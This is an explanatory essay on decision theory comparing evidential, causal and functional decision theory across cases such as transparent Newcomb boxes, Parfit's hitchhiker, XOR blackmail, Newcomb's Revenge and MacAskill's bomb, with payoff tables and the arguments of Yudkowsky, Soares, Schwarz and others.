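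| Policy | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Only B, whatever it holds | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both, whatever B holds | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if B is full, only B if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy earns $10 more on average than one-boxing does in the original problem, because the agent can see when the predictor has wrongly left B empty and take the $1,000.

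The ranking depends on what the predictor predicts. In Gibbard and Harper's case, as Meacham retells it, the predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will take, not what the agent would do if B were full. Someone who takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty would falsify every forecast, so the rules bar such people from playing. Someone who takes only B when it is full and both when it is empty would make either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor will then leave B empty. This policy, which is at the top of the table, now earns $1,000, and to get the million an agent must commit to taking only B even if B is empty.

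Suppose the boxes in Drescher's version are already set up behind a curtain, and the agent gets a free chance to bind itself to leaving A behind if B is full. A CDT agent declines, because the predictor already has its information. If an EDT agent thinks the predictor is as good at predicting this sort of commitment as it is at predicting choices, it accepts, because accepting is then strong evidence that B is full. It would accept the offer until the curtain rises, but would decline it after seeing the million dollars in B.

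In a footnote, Meacham considers whether EDT faces a problem like the one CDT faces when the predictor finishes before the agent is born. He imagines an agent whose first beliefs already include what the boxes hold. EDT never favours this agent binding itself to one box, so the agent takes both and ends up poor. Meacham denies that this counts against EDT as the other case counts against CDT. A CDT agent expects one-boxers to end up richer and takes both boxes anyway, whereas an agent that has always known B to be empty never expected to gain by one-boxing. The distinction seems sound, but it defends EDT only in this unusual case, because in the ordinary transparent problem an EDT agent expects, before it looks, that committed one-boxers will do better.

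Gibbard and Harper wanted this result. Evidential theorists ask why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so clever, but when the agent sees the contents first, evidential theory leaves its own followers just as poor. Arntzenius calls people who still take one box after seeing the contents "insane", and doesn't think getting the larger sum shows that they are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think these people are right to leave the $1,000, even if they never committed to doing so.

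### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who find one-boxing absurd here would still pay the driver in a similar story by the philosopher Derek Parfit (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984). In the original, Parfit's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, to be paid on arrival. But he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would break the promise. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

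Parfit considers the objection that he could simply decide to keep his promise, since making that decision would get him home. He answers that nobody can decide to do something they know they will not do. If he can make the decision, he must already believe that he is not the purely self-interested person in the story. Parfit doesn't conclude that the theory of self-interest is false. Under that theory, he should become trustworthy if he can, even though the payment itself is irrational. Causal theorists take much the same position about cultivating a disposition to one-box.

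Later versions raise the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's, the hitchhiker is dying, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem precisely equivalent to the one with transparent boxes. The driver plays the predictor, the ride is the million in B, and paying up is leaving A behind. The sums bear them out, if death in the desert counts as zero and an agent facing an empty B takes the $1,000 from A:

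| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the large benefit and gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| The agent gets the large benefit and keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The agent does not get the large benefit | $1,000 | $0 |

Every figure on the right is $1,000 lower than its neighbour, which doesn't affect how they compare with each other. A hitchhiker who would pay can expect $989,010, and one who would not can expect $10,000. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the full box. The EDT agent then knows it has survived, so paying would bring no further good news, and it keeps its money, as a CDT agent would. Agents of both kinds mostly die in the desert, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "stacked high with the corpses of such agents".

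Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people might nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. First, the box story draws attention to the money left behind, while the desert story draws attention to dying. Second, someone who doesn't pay the driver is betraying a person who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions so easily swayed by presentation deserve little trust.

Besides swaying people, the moral difference may change the payoffs. If you care about keeping promises, breaking one is a loss that the table leaves out, and even CDT may recommend that you pay. Parfit rules this out by making his traveller purely self-interested, but readers may find it hard to set aside their own scruples. Paying would probably seem much less obviously right if the driver had since died and the $1,000 would be burned.

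The two cases also differ in when the agent learns the terms. The hitchhiker knows them while the driver is still judging whether to trust him, so he can try to commit then to how he will act. Someone in front of two transparent boxes may be hearing of the game for the first time. To make the cases match, we should have the player meet the predictor beforehand and assure her that he will leave the $1,000. Taking both boxes then looks much more like cheating the driver. So part of the difference in people's intuitions may come from whether the agent had a chance to commit in time, which is a substantive difference between the cases and not just one of presentation.

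### The Yankees and the Red Sox

With transparent boxes, EDT and CDT fail together. Arntzenius also has a case in which only the EDT agent loses money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game the agent must choose one of two bets:

- a bet on the Yankees wins $1 if they win and loses $2 if they lose;
- a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 if they win and loses $1 if they lose.

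Without further information, the Yankees bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet has one of 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend the Yankees bet. But just before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win or lose.

If the EDT agent is told "you will win", it compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox, and backs the Red Sox. If it is told "you will lose", it compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox, and again backs the Red Sox. It therefore always bets on the weaker team. Over the ten games in Meacham's example, it can expect to win $2 once and lose $1 nine times, for a net loss of $7. If it binds itself to the Yankees before the first announcement, it can expect to win $1 nine times and lose $2 once, for a net gain of $7.

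A CDT agent also finishes $7 up, according to Arntzenius, without binding itself. Its bet has no effect on the game, so it keeps the probability of a Yankees win at 0.9 and ignores the announcements. Arntzenius adds in a footnote that he assumes this agent has no beliefs about which bet it will place. Without this assumption, an agent that is sure it will back the Yankees, and hears that it will lose, has to conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox bet look better. But if it expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement means that the Yankees will win, and it wants to switch back. The same instability arises in the Meta-Newcomb problem. The example therefore shows EDT losing money, but it shows CDT making money only for agents that have no beliefs about which bet they will place.

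Meacham uses the case to test the Binding Principle, under which a theory's losses don't count against it if binding would have prevented them. On this principle, neither the transparent boxes nor Arntzenius's baseball bets count against EDT, because an EDT agent able to bind itself would do so before it learned anything. CDT's losses would still count against it when the predictor finished before the agent was born. Causal theorists who want to use Arntzenius's example against EDT therefore have good reason to reject the principle, as Meacham does.

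### Paying not to know

An EDT agent that can't bind itself can avoid the information instead. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it would pay up to $979,000 of its expected winnings for a blindfold, because it expects to win $990,000 with one and $11,000 without. In the baseball case, it would pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays them $1. The agent pays because seeing the contents would lead its later self to make a choice it now thinks is bad. It would rather commit itself to one-boxing for free, but that option isn't available.

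Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT does something worse in a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red for tails and green for heads, but it shows the wrong color one time in ten. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and his captors then erase his memory of the round. He now sees red, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

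If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, the red light he sees may be one he rigged, so his confidence should drop to between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying, although paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the result depends on a disputed view of how to update beliefs without knowing which round it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the agent's willingness to pay for ignorance into an argument against EDT. They call it a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. The usual reason is that an agent can always ignore what it learns. Let *i* range over the things the agent might learn, and let V(*a*, *i*) be the value of act *a* when *i* is true. Then

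- with the information, the agent can expect the sum of Pr(*i*) × (the highest V(*a*, *i*) for any act *a*);
- without it, the agent can expect the highest value, for any single act *a*, of the sum of Pr(*i*) × V(*a*, *i*).

The first amount can't be smaller than the second, because an agent that picks the best act for each *i* does at least as well as one that must use the same act for all of them. But this holds only if Pr(*i*) is the same in both lines, and with transparent boxes it isn't. The probability of seeing a full box is 0.99 for an agent that would respond by leaving A behind, and 0.01 for one that would respond by taking both. A CDT agent treats this probability as fixed when comparing acts, so it sees no harm in looking.

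EDT's defenders can reply that information can harm a perfectly rational agent if other people predict how it will respond and act on the prediction. A shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe is of little use to a robber. If she learns it, and robbers know that she has and expect her to give it up under threat, she is in more danger, even though the information was free. She therefore has an ordinary causal reason to prefer not to know. So the principle about free information doesn't hold in every situation, and wanting a blindfold doesn't by itself prove an agent irrational.

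Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that knowing the combination harms the assistant only because robbers can predict how she will respond. If they could foresee that she would never open the safe, the knowledge would do her no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who follows their theory never expects to lose by learning something, because she always acts as she would have committed to act. The transparent boxes case fits this claim, since the best committed policy earns $10 more with the boxes open than one-boxing earns with B closed. But the claim holds only if other people respond to what the agent would do. If a predictor left B empty for anyone who looked inside, looking would cost the agent money under every theory.

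The reply works less well for the baseball bets. Nobody changes the odds, the stakes or the games because of what the agent will do, and the announcements are true. An EDT agent can still point out that among people who hear "you will lose", those who back the Red Sox lose $1 and those who back the Yankees lose $2, and that Red Sox backers also do better among people who hear "you will win". The agent ends up with less money only because Red Sox backers hear "you will lose" nine times as often as Yankees backers do. After the announcement, the agent compares itself with people who have heard the same thing and finds nothing to regret, but before it, the agent can compare ten games of backing each team and see that backing the Yankees yields $14 more.

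## XOR blackmail before and after the letter is read

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, which they called Evidential Blackmail, in which an honest predictor gets rich by choosing who receives a letter. The scheme works because EDT agents compare themselves only with people who have received the same news. Later writers mostly call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

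Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version about termites. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has a terrible infestation, which would cost it $1,000,000. It doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out, and then predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. In the letter she asks for $1,000 and states that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

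- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

She keeps to this rule, and the letter arrives. Should the agent pay?

Suppose for now that the predictor never makes a mistake. An EDT agent that has read the letter reasons that if it pays, it has no termites and loses $1,000, while if it refuses, it has termites and loses $1,000,000. So it pays. A CDT agent reasons that the house either has termites or doesn't, and that paying won't change that, so it refuses.

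### What the policy changes

Soares sets out the possibilities in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Letter and termites can combine in four ways, and each policy leaves two of them possible:

| | An agent that would pay | An agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
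| Letter and termites | Impossible | Loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | Loses $1,000 | Impossible |
| No letter, but termites | Loses $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| No letter, no termites | Impossible | Loses nothing |

Let *p* be the probability of termites before anyone hears from the predictor. The expected costs of the two policies are then

- paying: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000;
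- refusing: *p* × $1,000,000.

If *p* is 0.1, paying costs $100,900 on average and refusing costs $100,000. Refusing is cheaper for every value of *p* below 1, because the expected cost of the termites is the same either way.

Suppose 1,000 agents would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and a tenth of the houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. An agent's policy affects whether they get a letter but not whether they have termites, so each group has 100 infested houses, and the payers have also lost $900,000.

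Payers also get no better information for their money. An agent that knows the predictor is at work can tell whether its house has termites by whether a letter arrives, under either policy. A payer receives a letter exactly when the house is sound, and a refuser receives one exactly when it has termites, so the refuser's letter serves as a free warning to call the exterminator.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version uses larger sums. The agent is an artificial trader that will lose $150 million if a particular chief executive has to resign over a scandal, and it assigns this a 0.4% probability. The predictor is an AI researcher with access to the agent's source code, who asks for $100 million under the same rule. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $600,000, all of it from the scandal. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, because the researcher can also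 collect in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal.

In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith rejects CDT and doubts several of the usual counterexamples to EDT, including the baseball bets, but finds XOR blackmail "pretty solidly damning". He points out that the predictor could try the trick every day. An EDT agent would then be flooded with letters, but if it stopped paying, they would arrive as rarely as termites do.

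Carlsmith also changes the story to test whether the trouble is simply that the termites are already there. In his variant, the predictor plays the trick on everyone equally often, and the people who would refuse to pay get termites. When the letter arrives, it is still too late to do anything about the termites, so CDT still refuses. But refusers now lose $1,000,000 each time and payers lose only $1,000, and Carlsmith finds paying more intuitive here. A CDT agent would even commit itself to paying if it could do so before the prediction.

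The variant resembles Newcomb's problem much more closely than the original XOR blackmail case does. One-boxers find the million more often than two-boxers, whereas payers in the original case have termites exactly as often as everyone else. A one-boxer can therefore refuse to pay the predictor in the original case without accepting the two-boxer's argument that what is already settled should not affect the choice.

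### The same choice at three moments

Suppose the agent knows about the scheme in advance and *p* is again 0.1. It can consider which policy to commit to at three points: before the predictor investigates, after she has sent or withheld the letter but before the agent knows which, or after it has read the letter.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor investigates | Refuse (better by $900) | Refuse (better by $900) |
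| Letter sent or withheld, agent doesn't know which | Refuse (better by $900) | Refuse (better by $1,000 × the probability of a letter) |
| Letter read | Pay (better by $999,000) | Refuse (better by $1,000) |

The amounts in the CDT column vary because what the agent can influence changes over time. Paying never gains the agent anything. Before the investigation, committing to refuse stops the predictor from sending a letter if the house is sound, which saves $1,000 with probability 0.9. Afterwards, the agent can no longer affect whether a letter comes, but refusing still saves $1,000 if one has come. A CDT agent that expects to refuse assigns a probability of only 0.1 to having received one, so its expected saving is $100.

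The EDT column changes direction because of what the letter does to the probabilities. Before the agent knows whether there is a letter, its policy is no evidence about termites:

- Pr(termites given that it would pay) = 0.1;
- Pr(termites given that it would refuse) = 0.1.

Once it knows that the letter has come, its act is perfect evidence about them:

- Pr(termites given the letter and that it pays) = 0;
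- Pr(termites given the letter and that it refuses) = 1.

The same thing happens whenever two unrelated facts together determine who gets into a group. Suppose a club admits people who either sing or play the piano, but not both. If you hear a member sing, you know that she doesn't play. Yet her singing isn't what keeps her from playing, and the two talents may be unrelated outside the club. People who hold the predictor's letter are like the club's members, and an EDT agent compares its options by looking only at other people who hold the letter.

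When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, seeing the contents removes the connection between the agent's choice and the money, whereas in XOR blackmail the choice has no connection to the outcome until the letter creates one.

The relevant news is that a letter has come, and opening the envelope may add nothing to it. If the agent recognises the predictor's handwriting on the unopened envelope, EDT already recommends paying. An EDT agent that can't bind itself might therefore benefit from a secretary who throws such letters away before the agent hears of them. Beforehand, such a secretary is worth up to $900 to the agent, or up to $99.6 million in Soares and Fallenstein's version.

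A CDT agent has no use for the secretary or any other commitment device in XOR blackmail, because it knows it will refuse anyway. Only the EDT agent needs to bind itself here, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the CDT agent does. The EDT agent can commit until it learns of the letter, after which it no longer wants to. This deadline doesn't depend on the basis of the prediction, because a commitment to refuse saves money even if the predictor never notices it. If she wrongly expects payment and sends the letter when the house is sound, the agent keeps its $1,000.

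Soares's correspondent describes the same reversal without naming EDT, saying that at the start the best strategy is never to pay, but that given that a letter will come, the best strategy is to pay. Soares denies the second half. He thinks that someone holding the letter should redo the calculation from before it arrived. They lose $1,000,000 in the cases with termites whether or not they would pay, but in the other cases they lose $1,000 if they would pay and nothing if they would refuse, so they should refuse.

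This is the reasoning of functional decision theory (FDT), which agrees with CDT here about what to do but disagrees about why. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking an agent that has termites and has refused to pay what would have happened if it had paid. A CDT agent answers that it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also be $1,000 poorer, which means imagining that a predictor who never makes mistakes has made one. An FDT agent answers that it would still have had termites, but the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. Many people find this odd, because the agent is already holding the letter. But the termites are there in both answers, so neither agent sees any point in paying.

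### Is it blackmail?

Yudkowsky has objected to the name of the case because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, and he seems to be right. A blackmailer threatens to do something harmful unless the victim pays. This predictor didn't bring the termites, can't take them away, and will do nothing further if the agent refuses. Paying her looks like good news because it indicates that the house has no termites, but the only people who pay her are those whose houses already had none.

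The difference affects what a commitment to refuse can achieve. In Retro Blackmail, where a researcher may release a virus that harms both sides, an agent known to refuse avoids both the virus and the payment. In the termite case, such an agent avoids only the payment. It still gets a letter whenever it has termites, but it has no reason to mind, since the letter gives it accurate information about its house for free.

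### A less accurate predictor

A perfect predictor makes the case easy to state, but the correspondent suspected that it also caused the trouble. Soares replied that the problem works just as well if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even 51% of the time if the termite damage costs enough more than the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares leave adapting the case to an imperfect predictor as a trivial exercise for the reader.

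Let *a* be the probability that the predictor correctly foresees the agent's response, regardless of what it is or whether there are termites. She still knows for certain whether there are termites. Because she is honest but sometimes wrong about the agent, her letter can now only state what she expects the agent to do. All four combinations of letter and termites are possible under either policy. An agent that would pay receives a letter with probability (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*), and loses $1,000 each time. An agent that would refuse never loses the $1,000. Before the letter, refusing is therefore better at any level of accuracy.

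After the letter, an EDT agent has to work out how likely termites are on each supposition:

- if it pays, *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*];
- if it refuses, *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

With *p* at 0.1, the expected costs come out as follows. A policy of refusing costs $100,000 beforehand in every row.

| Accuracy | Policy of paying, judged beforehand | Paying, given the letter | Refusing, given the letter |
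|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,900 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | $100,892 | $2,121 | $916,667 |
| 51% | $100,508 | $97,457 | $103,659 |
| 50% | $100,500 | $101,000 | $100,000 |

At 51% accuracy, the letter is barely informative, but an EDT agent still pays. It stops only when the accuracy falls to about 50.14%. The reversal therefore doesn't require perfect prediction, though it does depend on termites costing a thousand times as much as the payment.

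Soares and Fallenstein's original version is much more sensitive to the researcher's accuracy, because the scandal costs only one and a half times what the researcher demands and is very unlikely to begin with. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, an agent that received the message and refused would face a 28% chance of scandal, or an expected loss of about $43 million. EDT would then recommend keeping the $100 million. By the same formulas, EDT recommends paying only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor "for simplicity", but with their numbers EDT's recommendation depends heavily on that assumption.

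### Can EDT avoid paying?

An evidential theorist might accept the result and defend paying. Among people who have the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so paying seems to be the better policy. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The payers who got letters had sound houses before they decided, and paying made each of them $1,000 poorer. Two-boxers make much the same argument about one-boxers who find a million dollars, so an evidential theorist may not be persuaded. The evidential theorist will find it harder to explain away the fact that payers do worse on average when the comparison includes people who got no letter.

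Experience might not stop an EDT agent from paying either. Suppose that the scheme repeats, with a fresh 10% chance of termites each time, and that the agent treats refusing now as proof that it will always refuse. It then expects to save $900 a round, so it would take 1,110 rounds to make up for the bad news that refusing brings today.

Other defences try to show that EDT, properly applied, refuses to pay. The best known is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". Eells argued that an agent who knows its own inclinations already has whatever evidence its act would provide. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a craving for tobacco. A smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Richard Jeffrey's related idea of *ratification* requires an agent to choose only an act that still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it.

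Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly, and even if it already knows that it will pay. Given the letter, refusing would still mean that it has termites, so paying still looks better.

This is true if the predictor is infallible about the act itself, including any slip between deciding and acting. It is less clear if she predicts only the decision. Suppose an agent has decided to pay and has received the letter. The predictor foresaw the decision, so the house is sound, and it will be sound even if the agent somehow fails to sign the cheque. Given its decision to pay, the agent would therefore rather not pay, so the decision fails Jeffrey's test. A decision to refuse passes the test, because the letter then means the house has termites whether or not the agent signs the cheque.

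Ratification may thus rescue EDT from some versions of the case, but the same test rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads only the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that ratification can make EDT take both boxes. Carlsmith says that EDT would lose much of its appeal for him if the tickle defence made it behave like CDT, since he is interested in it largely because it takes one box.

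An EDT agent can also refuse to pay for a purely formal reason. EDT evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, which isn't possible for an act with probability zero. If the agent is completely certain that it will refuse, it has no expected cost of paying to compare, so it refuses by default, and this justifies its certainty. When the letter comes, it concludes that it has termites and calls the exterminator.

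The agent must be completely certain that it will refuse. If it gives paying even one chance in a billion, it can still suppose that it pays, and since the predictor is perfect, that would mean the house is sound. It again compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, so it pays. Likewise, an agent certain that it will pay can't consider refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme prior beliefs can be made to do anything.

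They add a case to show that beliefs short of certainty can have a similar effect. An agent may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits its brain and makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has struck, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, as it expected. By similar reasoning, an agent that expects to take the $100 takes the $100. Both agents follow EDT and have accurate beliefs about themselves, but the first ends up with $99 less.

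Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reply that the defence from certainty gives credit to the wrong thing, since someone must first work out that refusing is best and then make sure the agent starts out certain that it will refuse. Following James Joyce, they conclude that a theory that needs this sort of help can't claim to be the right account of rational choice. Wells raises a related worry in *Evidence and Rationalization*. If a student should study for tomorrow's test, it seems she can't do anything to make it the case that she shouldn't, but Wells argues that if EDT is true, such manoeuvres are possible and sometimes advisable.

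The reply has less force against an agent that made itself certain by committing earlier. Such an agent relied on EDT's own advice, which favours refusing until the letter comes, rather than on a convenient prior. If it bound itself properly, the probability that it pays is zero. But according to the forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an EDT agent can save itself in this way only if, before learning the crucial information, it fully understands the situation and has a chance to commit. Nothing in the original termite story suggests that the agent had heard of the scheme before the letter came. It may well learn the rules from the letter, and by then EDT favours paying.

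To be safe, the agent would have needed a carefully worded general commitment that covered schemes it had never heard of. A rule against paying for good news about things it can't affect would protect it from the predictor's letters, but would also make it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where leaving the $1,000 behind is paying for such news. A rule to do whatever it would have chosen to commit to beforehand gives the action EDT would have endorsed beforehand in both cases. An EDT agent that thought of this rule before the letter arrived would have good reason to bind itself to it, but one that first thinks of it after reading the letter will calculate that adopting it now means having termites.

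## Acting as one would have committed, without having done so

Yudkowsky and Soares think that it is never too late to follow such a rule, even for an agent with the letter in its hand. In their view, an agent that never committed to anything should still do what it would have committed to do. Their argument from precommitment uses the case in which the agent sees two full boxes:

1. An agent with advance notice of the game would have been rational to commit itself to leaving A behind.
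2. The commitment would have paid only because the predictor could foresee the act. The pill, contract or vow has no value of its own.
3. An agent that predictably leaves A behind without a pill, contract or vow gets the same prediction and the same million.
4. It is therefore rational to leave A behind, whether or not one ever committed to doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who relies on a commitment device has to see the problem coming and may have to pay for the device. They call relying on such measures "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". They also expect the correct theory of rational choice to recommend its own use. CDT doesn't, since a CDT agent with the chance to rewrite itself would stop following CDT in future problems.

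### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

Even if it would have been rational to bind yourself to an act earlier, it may not be rational to do it now. Suppose a traveller could have saved $100 by buying a non-refundable ticket, but paid full fare for a refundable one. On the morning of the flight she feels ill. Buying the cheaper ticket would have been sensible, and if she had bought it, she would have flown anyway to avoid wasting it. It doesn't follow that she should fly now, when she can get her money back.

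Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because the airline gives its discount for buying the ticket, regardless of who flies, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards the behaviour she foresees. The argument therefore applies only to cases where a commitment helps solely by making behaviour foreseeable.

A causal theorist can grant that claim too and still resist the conclusion. To "predictably leave A behind" is to have a certain character when the predictor gathers her information, and then to leave $1,000 behind later. The character earns the agent the million, and the later act costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the character hardly ever occurs without the act, since a reliable predictor seldom fills the box for someone who would go on to take the $1,000. But whether to treat the prediction as fixed was the original dispute, and talk of commitment has not settled it. They more or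 less concede this when they write that the argument from precommitment gets its "teeth" from another argument, that agents who follow their theory end up richer.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the deadlock by comparing decision theory with drug trials, where an experimenter changes one thing, holds other causes steady and measures the result. If she changes the act and leaves the prediction alone, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If she changes the decision theory that people follow and lets an accurate predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing yield about $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene prefers to test theories, because it seems odd that being rational should hold a person back the way false beliefs or bad luck do.

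Greene's approach also depends on when the prediction was made, because the imagined experiment starts when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor finished before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the boxes, and Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. This defence of one-boxing therefore covers someone whose brain a predictor scanned last night, but not someone whose predictor finished a century ago. Yudkowsky and Soares intend the argument from precommitment to cover both.

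Burgess, who divides the problem into two stages, accepts that the rational advice changes once the predictor has her information. So does James Joyce, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite a 2015 conversation with him. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for ways of deciding that our best theory endorses. They count it in CDT's favour that its flaws show up by its own standards, but they don't think a theory can be right if it recommends abandoning it. The dispute is partly about a word, but the views differ in practice when an agent has made no commitment and the predictor has left, because Burgess then tells the agent to take both boxes.

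Schwarz objects to the argument on different grounds. He holds that an agent bound to one-boxing never *decides* to take one box. If so, its behaviour doesn't show what someone who still has a decision to make should do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that only the action matters for practical purposes, and it is true that a predictor of actions doesn't need to predict whether the agent deliberates.

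Schwarz also notes that someone might argue that if it is good to be an agent that blindly does what successful agents do, then perhaps one should do those things deliberately because successful agents are disposed to do them. He counts functional decision theory among the theories that result. He objects that nobody can say which agents are successful without knowing which predictors they will meet.

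### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz supports this objection with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the usual ones, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb problem. She has put a million in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and left it empty if the agent would take only one.

Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and FDT agents would do so too, since the demon has not tried to predict this choice. If she has made no mistake, those who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and those who would one-box there leave with $1,000. With a demon and a predictor who are each right 99% of the time, the expected amounts are:

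| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Someone who expects to meet each problem once does $1,000 better overall with the two-boxing disposition. One-boxers do better only if they are at least slightly more likely to meet the original predictor. The case therefore counts against binding oneself to one-boxing for life without knowing which problems one will meet, a policy that Schwarz attributes to Wolfgang Spohn.

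Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a mind reader who pays a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and they call such problems unfair. They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They claim only that functional decision theory (FDT) does best in fair problems, since one can always invent a game that punishes agents who follow a given theory. They admit that the definition needs work. If someone punishes everybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, the outcome depends only on actions, but that agent always loses.

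Schwarz thinks the two cases are completely analogous, because each demon rewards a disposition. Greene's test for a proper comparison also seems to admit Newcomb's Revenge, because it excludes only rewards that depend on which decision theory the agent follows, and this demon's reward depends on an act.

The cases still differ, because in Newcomb's problem the agent is now making the very choice that the predictor tried to foresee, while in Newcomb's Revenge it is making some other choice. This matters to the question of which choice is rational, but not to the question of what sort of agent it is best to become, which depends on how often each demon turns up.

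A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the vengeful kind is rare but the original kind is very common, because people constantly judge one another's character to decide how far to trust them, and give more to those who would not abuse the trust. Schwarz answered that such cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money or some other simple reward. Real people also care about the other person, their own integrity and their reputation, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

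The commenter is probably right about the frequencies. A gang might admit only those who would cheat a friend, but most employers, lenders and spouses look for people who wouldn't. Schwarz's answer weakens the inference from this to one-boxing. If honest people keep their word for reasons that CDT already recognises, their success doesn't show that anyone should leave $1,000 behind when only money is at stake.

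### The bomb in the left-hand box

When you can see that both boxes are full, following the best policy costs you $1,000. In a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), following it would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to what you do.

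The case is clearest if the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. A policy of taking Left then kills you once in a trillion trillion times and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Beforehand, you would do better to commit to Left unless you valued your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. FDT therefore recommends taking Left, even though you can see the bomb there.

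MacAskill holds that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Here that means paying the $100.

Defenders of FDT reply that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. They compare the rare person who does to a gambler who loses a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, then complains that it was a bad bet. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler has already lost the stake, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take the other box. A closer parallel would be a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and whom nobody can force to pay.

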